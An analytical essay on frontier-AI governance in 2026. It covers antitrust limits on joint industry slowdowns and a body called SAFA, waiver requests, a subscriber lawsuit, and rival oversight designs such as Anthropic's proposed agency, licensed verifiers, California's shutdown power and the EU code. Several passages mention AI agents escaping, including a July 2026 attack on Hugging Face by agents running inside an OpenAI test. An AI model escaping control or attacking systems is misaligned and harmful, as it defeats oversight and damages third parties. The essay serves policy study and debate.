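Amazon, Microsoft and Google could enforce SAFA's tests by keeping models that failed them off their cloud services, much as shops enforce video-game ratings. Each company could usually adopt that policy lawfully on its own, but if they adopted it together, they would be organising what lawyers call a group boycott.

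The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A maker of gas burners claimed that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its product and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Court let the claim proceed without requiring proof of wider harm to the public. It has since relaxed its approach to boycotts and now condemns them outright mainly when the group has market power or controls something its rivals need. The three cloud companies might well qualify, and they have a motive to exclude rivals because they also build frontier models.

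SAFA could lower the risk by publishing test results and letting each cloud company decide how to respond. But then a company that wanted more customers could host a model that its rivals had turned away. For any voluntary body, a joint refusal to host is the penalty most likely to make developers comply, but it is also among the most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Withholding a benefit from outsiders can raise similar objections. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave members of a security consortium exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that an analysis in ProMarket argued this could breach the Sherman Act. Anthropic could reasonably answer that attackers could also use the model to find flaws, but it would need to explain how it chose the members.

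### Agreeing to slow down

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most serious obstacle to an agreement on pace. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition was generally good for buyers, and competitors could not justify restraining it by arguing that it was dangerous. An industry that wanted an exception had to persuade Congress.

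Dario Amodei's argument for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument. They feared that price competition would make them cut corners, and he fears that competition on speed will make AI developers do the same. The engineers' ban was crude because it applied to simple projects as well as dangerous ones, whereas a rule for a few very capable models could suit its purpose much better. The Court also accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, so the case does not rule out every safety rule that rivals write.

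Companies can also use joint work to delay safety improvements. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest US carmakers and their trade association of doing this with pollution controls. The companies had pooled their research and patents since the 1950s. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete to install the equipment first, which let all of them put off the expense. They settled that October without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement restricted their exchange of emissions research.

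The European Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions is firmer evidence, because the companies admitted their part. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met to discuss technology that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

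Roger Alford, a former Justice Department official, warns that AI companies could face a similar charge of fixing quality if they collectively agreed not to deploy safety measures, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A common standard could lead to such an agreement. If SAFA required 30 days of testing and its members privately understood that nobody would test for longer, the minimum would also become a maximum, and customers could no longer choose a more careful developer. SAFA should state plainly that any member may exceed its standards.

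Neither car case settles whether an agreement to slow down is lawful, because such an agreement limits capability rather than safety. Holland & Knight argue that a judge could treat it as a limit on output, and that a safety rationale would probably not make it lawful if restricting output were its only purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic, he thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and count as "ancillary restraints".

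An ancillary restraint is a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. For instance, if three companies built a shared facility to test whether models can escape, each might promise not to release a model while it was being tested. That promise would serve the project, but a promise to release nothing before June, with no tests to finish, would be much harder to defend.

John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made their position worse by emphasising the slowdown. He told Clubic that they could have stressed common safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. Better wording would not protect an agreement whose real aim was delay, but the design of the rule can matter. A company with better safety engineers can still get ahead if each company may release its model as soon as it passes an agreed test, but not if they must all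 wait for a fixed date.

Amodei proposed something close to the test-based version, in which a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to meet set safety conditions before development continued. According to Holland & Knight, he also suggested that companies might limit the computing power they use in training or their use of AI to improve AI. Those limits would be legally riskier because they would apply no matter how safe a model was.

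### Do the companies need a waiver?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He did not think officials had to take part in them. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on AI risks for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

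OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, most of which are probably lawful already. Amodei also wanted companies to set common limits on development, which he recognised as "legally challenging", and he is probably right that those limits need help from the government.

The request may also have grown. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

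Antitrust officials from both parties have been unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, warned that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for protection from new competitors. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. Kanter's position reassures companies that share warnings, but it leaves unclear whether a common limit on training would count as genuine safety work.

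The Justice Department was more open to discussion. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who then headed the antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance on cyber threats to cover AI. He added that any frontier developer could have a meeting if it wanted one, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

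New guidance would be useful because the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 (AI Central). Those guidelines dated from 2000, and the agencies were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The available forms of reassurance vary considerably in strength.

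| Form | Who can give it | Would it stop a private lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | No, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Business-review letter about a specific plan | The Justice Department | No; it gives the department's current enforcement intentions |
| Exemption | Congress | Yes, if Congress writes it that way |

An agency cannot create an exemption by itself, as Mondaq points out. If Amodei's waiver were only a promise not to prosecute, customers could still sue. A US exemption also would not bind the European Commission, which could act against an agreement that affected European customers.

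Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier AI companies have more room to work together on safety than one might assume from the debate over an antitrust waiver. They could test this by describing one modest project, such as a joint test for escaping AI agents, and asking the Justice Department for a business-review letter. A favourable answer would not cover a slowdown, but it would help other companies decide whether to join the project.

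### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then also known as SpaceXAI). They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

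According to the plaintiffs, the companies made most of this agreement in public on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to companies slowing down individually.

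The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if the most powerful technology companies controlled safety through private agreements. Like Amodei, he fears an AI catastrophe, but he trusts companies more when they compete than when they cooperate.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Courts generally look for a commitment to a common plan, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Musk's public endorsement, for example, set no date or limit. The July statement is also weak evidence, because competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Private messages from the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be much more damaging than the public posts.

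Delays since September could help either the plaintiffs or the companies. A judge might see a delayed model as a sign of collusion if the delay made sense only when rivals delayed too, but the delay would look independent if the company had its own reason, such as an agent that had escaped. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost by estimating how good their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement.

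Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, lists the case among the quarter's new developments. Antitrust class actions usually take years, so a court is very unlikely to have decided by early December whether the companies broke the law. The plaintiffs' claims are still unproven, and the lawyers' views on pacing agreements are predictions.

### Does the White House Accord give cover?

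A company might argue that the White House Accord protects it because President Trump signed a text in which the companies agreed to meet regularly and establish standards. The companies could use the Accord to show that they met openly and for safety reasons, which would help them under the rule of reason, where purpose is relevant.

The Accord would not, however, make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that even if officials had "tacitly approved" the scheme, the companies had no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity.

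The Justice Department referred to the Accord in its guidance on corporate AI compliance on 3 December 2026, but that guidance is not an antitrust waiver. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes a memo about how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls, and the department stressed that the memo created no new legal obligations.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can already sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to meet a national defence need, and companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not meet the need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The government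 would have to argue that pacing AI serves national defence, which would be difficult for an administration that has refused to slow AI down. The Accord's single page contains no indication that officials tried to use the procedure.

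## Who should have the power to stop an unsafe model?

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to hold back one another's models, and no US agency has a general power to do so. Companies, politicians and critics have proposed several solutions, but they disagree about who should decide and when. A power to block a model's release, for example, would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running in a test inside OpenAI.

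| Design | Who would decide | What they could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body alone | Its member companies | Nothing by force | SAFA planned |
| Industry body under supervision | The body, with a government agency above it | Eventually, release in the US | White House draft stalled in August |
| Federal agency | The agency, perhaps through a court | New releases and, in extreme cases, use of existing models | Proposed |
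| Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers report, the state acts | Nothing yet in California, where officials want a shutdown power | Partly law |
| International institution | Governments | Not specified | Leaders have asked the UN's members to explore it |
| No new regulator | Each company, existing agencies and courts | Whatever current law allows | The present position in the US |

### An industry body, with or without supervision

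People who want the industry to act alone argue mainly that companies have more speed and expertise. California's bill on private AI verifiers, SB 813, gives them some support on speed. Legislators received the bill in February 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria that verifiers must meet. That timeline spans more than 26 months, while Hassabis wanted tests revised perhaps every three months. But companies can be slow too. The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to settle an information-sharing agreement, which did not oblige any of them to delay a model.

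The main weakness of a voluntary body is that it has no power to stop a model. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, pointed out to defenders of voluntary standards that the anti-money-laundering Financial Action Task Force and the Basel committee on banking worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. He also warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover", TechCentral reported. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

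Government supervision, as Hassabis originally proposed, would provide the penalty. The companies would contribute money and engineers, and an agency would make the results binding, much as the SEC does for FINRA. But this requires an administration willing to supervise. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs. The government would also keep its other powers, so officials who disliked the body's verdict on a model could still use those.

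### Amodei's agency

Dario Amodei wants the government to have the power to stop an unsafe model. Until 2026 he supported only transparency laws, because he thought the dangers were too vague for legislators to target. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's own Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to be able to block or reverse a release.

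Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that fills in the details. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train, and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It deals with four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The process would run roughly like this:

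1. The developer tests its models and publishes the results, with an overall risk report at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted report, examines the most capable models and publishes a review, including any disagreement with the developer.
3. The agency checks for four violations: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
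4. If it finds one, it can seek a fine, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The best argument for this design is that a public agency can impose a penalty that a company cannot escape by resigning. That power could be misused politically, so Anthropic lists safeguards that legislators could choose from. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary orders in an emergency. It might also be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That limit would protect a company from a hostile president, but it would also leave the agency with no grounds to act if a qualified evaluator with plenty of time and access wrongly cleared a model.

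The comparison with aviation also makes Anthropic's framework look slightly stronger than it is. The FAA certifies a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Under the framework, a developer would not need an agency's approval before each release, and most remedies would come after deployment. That may be soon enough for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would be too late for one whose weights anyone can download.

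OpenAI has proposed a regime in which the evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute, a US think tank, objects that most of what the regime needs does not exist yet, including the organisations that would carry out the assessments. Anthropic's plan has the same problem, and the company concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluation.

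### Licensed private verifiers

A government could instead decide who is competent to test models and leave the testing to private firms. Amodei accepts this as one way to run his scheme and calls it a "regulatory markets" approach. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the idea for AI in 2019. In their proposal, the government sets the safety requirements and private verifiers compete on quality and price to check that they are met, so the government does not have to employ every specialist itself. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also use licensed private verifiers.

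Neither of the two laws California passed on the subject on 9 September 2026 creates a power to stop a model. Nine days later, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward some of the deadlines. Illinois's law goes further in one respect by making audits compulsory.

| Law | What it requires | From when | Role for an industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | A state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations"; no developer has to use one | Criteria due by 1 May 2027, originally 1 January 2028 | No power, but the agency must consider existing industry standards and consult engineers from competing AI companies |
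| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register and meet rules on independence | Registry due by 1 December 2027; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large developers must have yearly independent audits | 2028 | None reported |

SB 813 encourages audits by making them relevant in lawsuits over harm from AI systems. An audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Mondaq's legal commentary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the exact meaning is unclear, but that a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also count against a company that ignored its findings.

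The bill was stronger in its 2025 version, which would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. In July 2026 it would still have created a state commission on AI safety standards, according to its title in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped both ideas before passing it.

SAFA could still have some influence under these laws by writing standards that the California agency adopts. An earlier state law, SB 53, makes large developers describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, which gives the Frontier Model Forum's guidance a small legal role. But SAFA would have trouble qualifying as a verifier of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, because the agency must consider whether a company controls its verifier.

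Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the laws, saying "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought California was creating its own audit rules before national and international standards were ready (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

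#### Choosing a lenient verifier

A more basic weakness is that verifiers need clients. SB 813 lets a company pay its verifier as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the verifier may still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

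An invented example shows how much the choice of verifier can matter. Suppose that each of five verifiers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a certain dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. A company that may try all five and publish only the best result will get a clearance with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. If an official assigns one verifier at random, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If two must both clear the model, it falls to 1 per cent. Real verifiers use similar tests and would tend to make the same mistakes, so neither shopping nor a second opinion would change the odds this much. Anthropic suggests rating verifiers, assigning the best of them at random in high-stakes cases and paying them from a common industry fund.

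#### California's proposed kill switch

In November, Newsom's advisers, including Hadfield, recommended a much stronger system. The state would set compulsory standards, license the verifiers, and consider assigning them to companies. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design successor models, so the rules would cover a company's internal work before it released anything.

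Under a California proposal, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger passed.

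This plan is the most direct answer to who should stop a model, but officials might have only hours to judge evidence that few people understand. A mistaken order would cut off every business that relied on the model. The plan also needs legislation. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office.

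### Europe's code of practice

In the European Union, companies have already helped to write rules that a public authority can enforce. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Anthropic chose. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that explains how developers could meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with advice from about 1,000 participants, including the developers.

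The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that rejects or leaves the code is still subject to the Act and its regulator, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. The plan for SAFA lacks this safeguard.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use these powers against a popular product, or whether it has enough engineers to judge when it should. The code's critics can also fairly ask how much the developers softened it during drafting.

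### An international institution

National rules do little about a dangerous model from a country without such rules. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement asking UN members to consider a new body that would write common standards and make it possible to check compliance. Governments would also meet there whenever a model passed an agreed capability threshold. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders among its supporters, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and the European Commission. These leaders also want compulsory testing before deployment.

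A second argument for such an institution is fairness. South Africa's TechCentral complained that Hassabis's plan gave no African government a say in which models would reach its market. An international body could give countries that use frontier models but do not build them some say in the rules.

The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign the statement, and neither did Britain or France. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The proposed institution would convene governments rather than direct companies, so even if it worked perfectly, somebody with power over the developer would still have to stop the model.

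### No new regulator

Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to be responsible for its own models and thinks even a month's delay would help China. Jensen Huang reportedly also opposed the White House draft. President Trump says the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails would endanger the American lead (NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026)).

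Trump has a point about existing powers, because his administration has already used them to stop two models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Existing law can also punish a company afterwards, as California is trying to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI. People who doubt that legislators can predict the next danger may reasonably prefer general laws that courts apply to actual harm.

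The June order is also the best evidence against relying on those powers. It concerned foreign users, yet Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from the rest overnight. Officials were applying rules made for physical exports, and Anthropic complained that the negotiations had no protocol. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could use the same tool "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". Without a regulator, the government can therefore still shut models down, with few rules about when to do so.

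### Do the companies' proposals protect incumbents?

On the day Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The economic argument for that accusation is sound but limited. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 4 per cent.

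Anthropic's thresholds spare most small companies this cost. But they would also exempt a start-up that earned $100 million and spent $800 million on research, even if it had trained a very capable model that was as dangerous as Anthropic's. Extending the rules to such start-ups would close this safety gap but help incumbents. No design avoids this trade-off entirely, though a public fund could pay for small developers' tests.

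The accusation applies most strongly to a private body whose founders write the tests, choose the auditors and decide who may join, and less to a public agency that must treat equally capable models alike and defend its decisions in court. A company's motive is also a poor guide to whether its proposal is right. Anthropic could gain from strict testing and still be correct that the public needs it.

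### What would settle the disagreements?

#### Do private standards delay law or prepare it?

In other industries, self-regulation has sometimes prevented legislation and sometimes become the basis for regulation. Congress dropped its video-game bill once publishers had created a ratings board, and US officials turned many of the oil industry's standards into regulations. In California, self-regulation seems to have provoked legislation. Newsom presented his November plan as a response to a president who "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves".

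If legislators try to make SAFA's standards compulsory, the founders' reactions would be a good test of their intentions. A company that already follows a standard should have to change little to comply with such a law, so its opposition would suggest that it wanted to be free to stop following the standard. OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, but that is weak evidence because neither requires it to hire an auditor. Opposition to a state law would also be weak evidence, since a company may sincerely want one national rule. A federal bill would be a better test, and OpenAI has asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

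#### Can government hire the expertise?

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit some engineers whom AI companies would pay far more, although supporters of an industry body doubt that officials can attract such people. Anthropic, itself an AI company, thinks a public agency could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators.

A developer could compare how well government and private teams detect dangerous behaviours by planting, say, 20 in a model, giving both teams that model, and counting how many each found within 30 days. If the private team found 17 and the government team 15, many people would accept the difference in return for the government team's independence, but they should not accept it if the government team found only four. The trial would need repeating as models changed, and staff turnover would show whether the government could keep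 the people it had hired.

#### Will companies submit to a body they can leave?

Nuclear operators have stayed in INPO despite harsh grades, but they would probably lose their insurance if they left. X, by contrast, left the board of the internet platforms' counter-terrorism forum and kept its website running. Meta's refusal to sign the European code suggests that at least one large AI developer will stay out of a voluntary scheme it dislikes, even when a regulator backs it.

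Anthropic's six-week delay in November does not settle whether a voluntary body can work, because no outside body asked for it. A better test would be a case in which SAFA told a member to hold back a profitable model, the member disagreed, and a rival was about to release something similar. For outsiders to judge, SAFA would have to publish its adverse findings and what each company did next. If members complied in several such cases, that would be strong evidence that a voluntary body can work. Even a long record of companies fixing easily fixed problems would not be, because they would probably have fixed those anyway.
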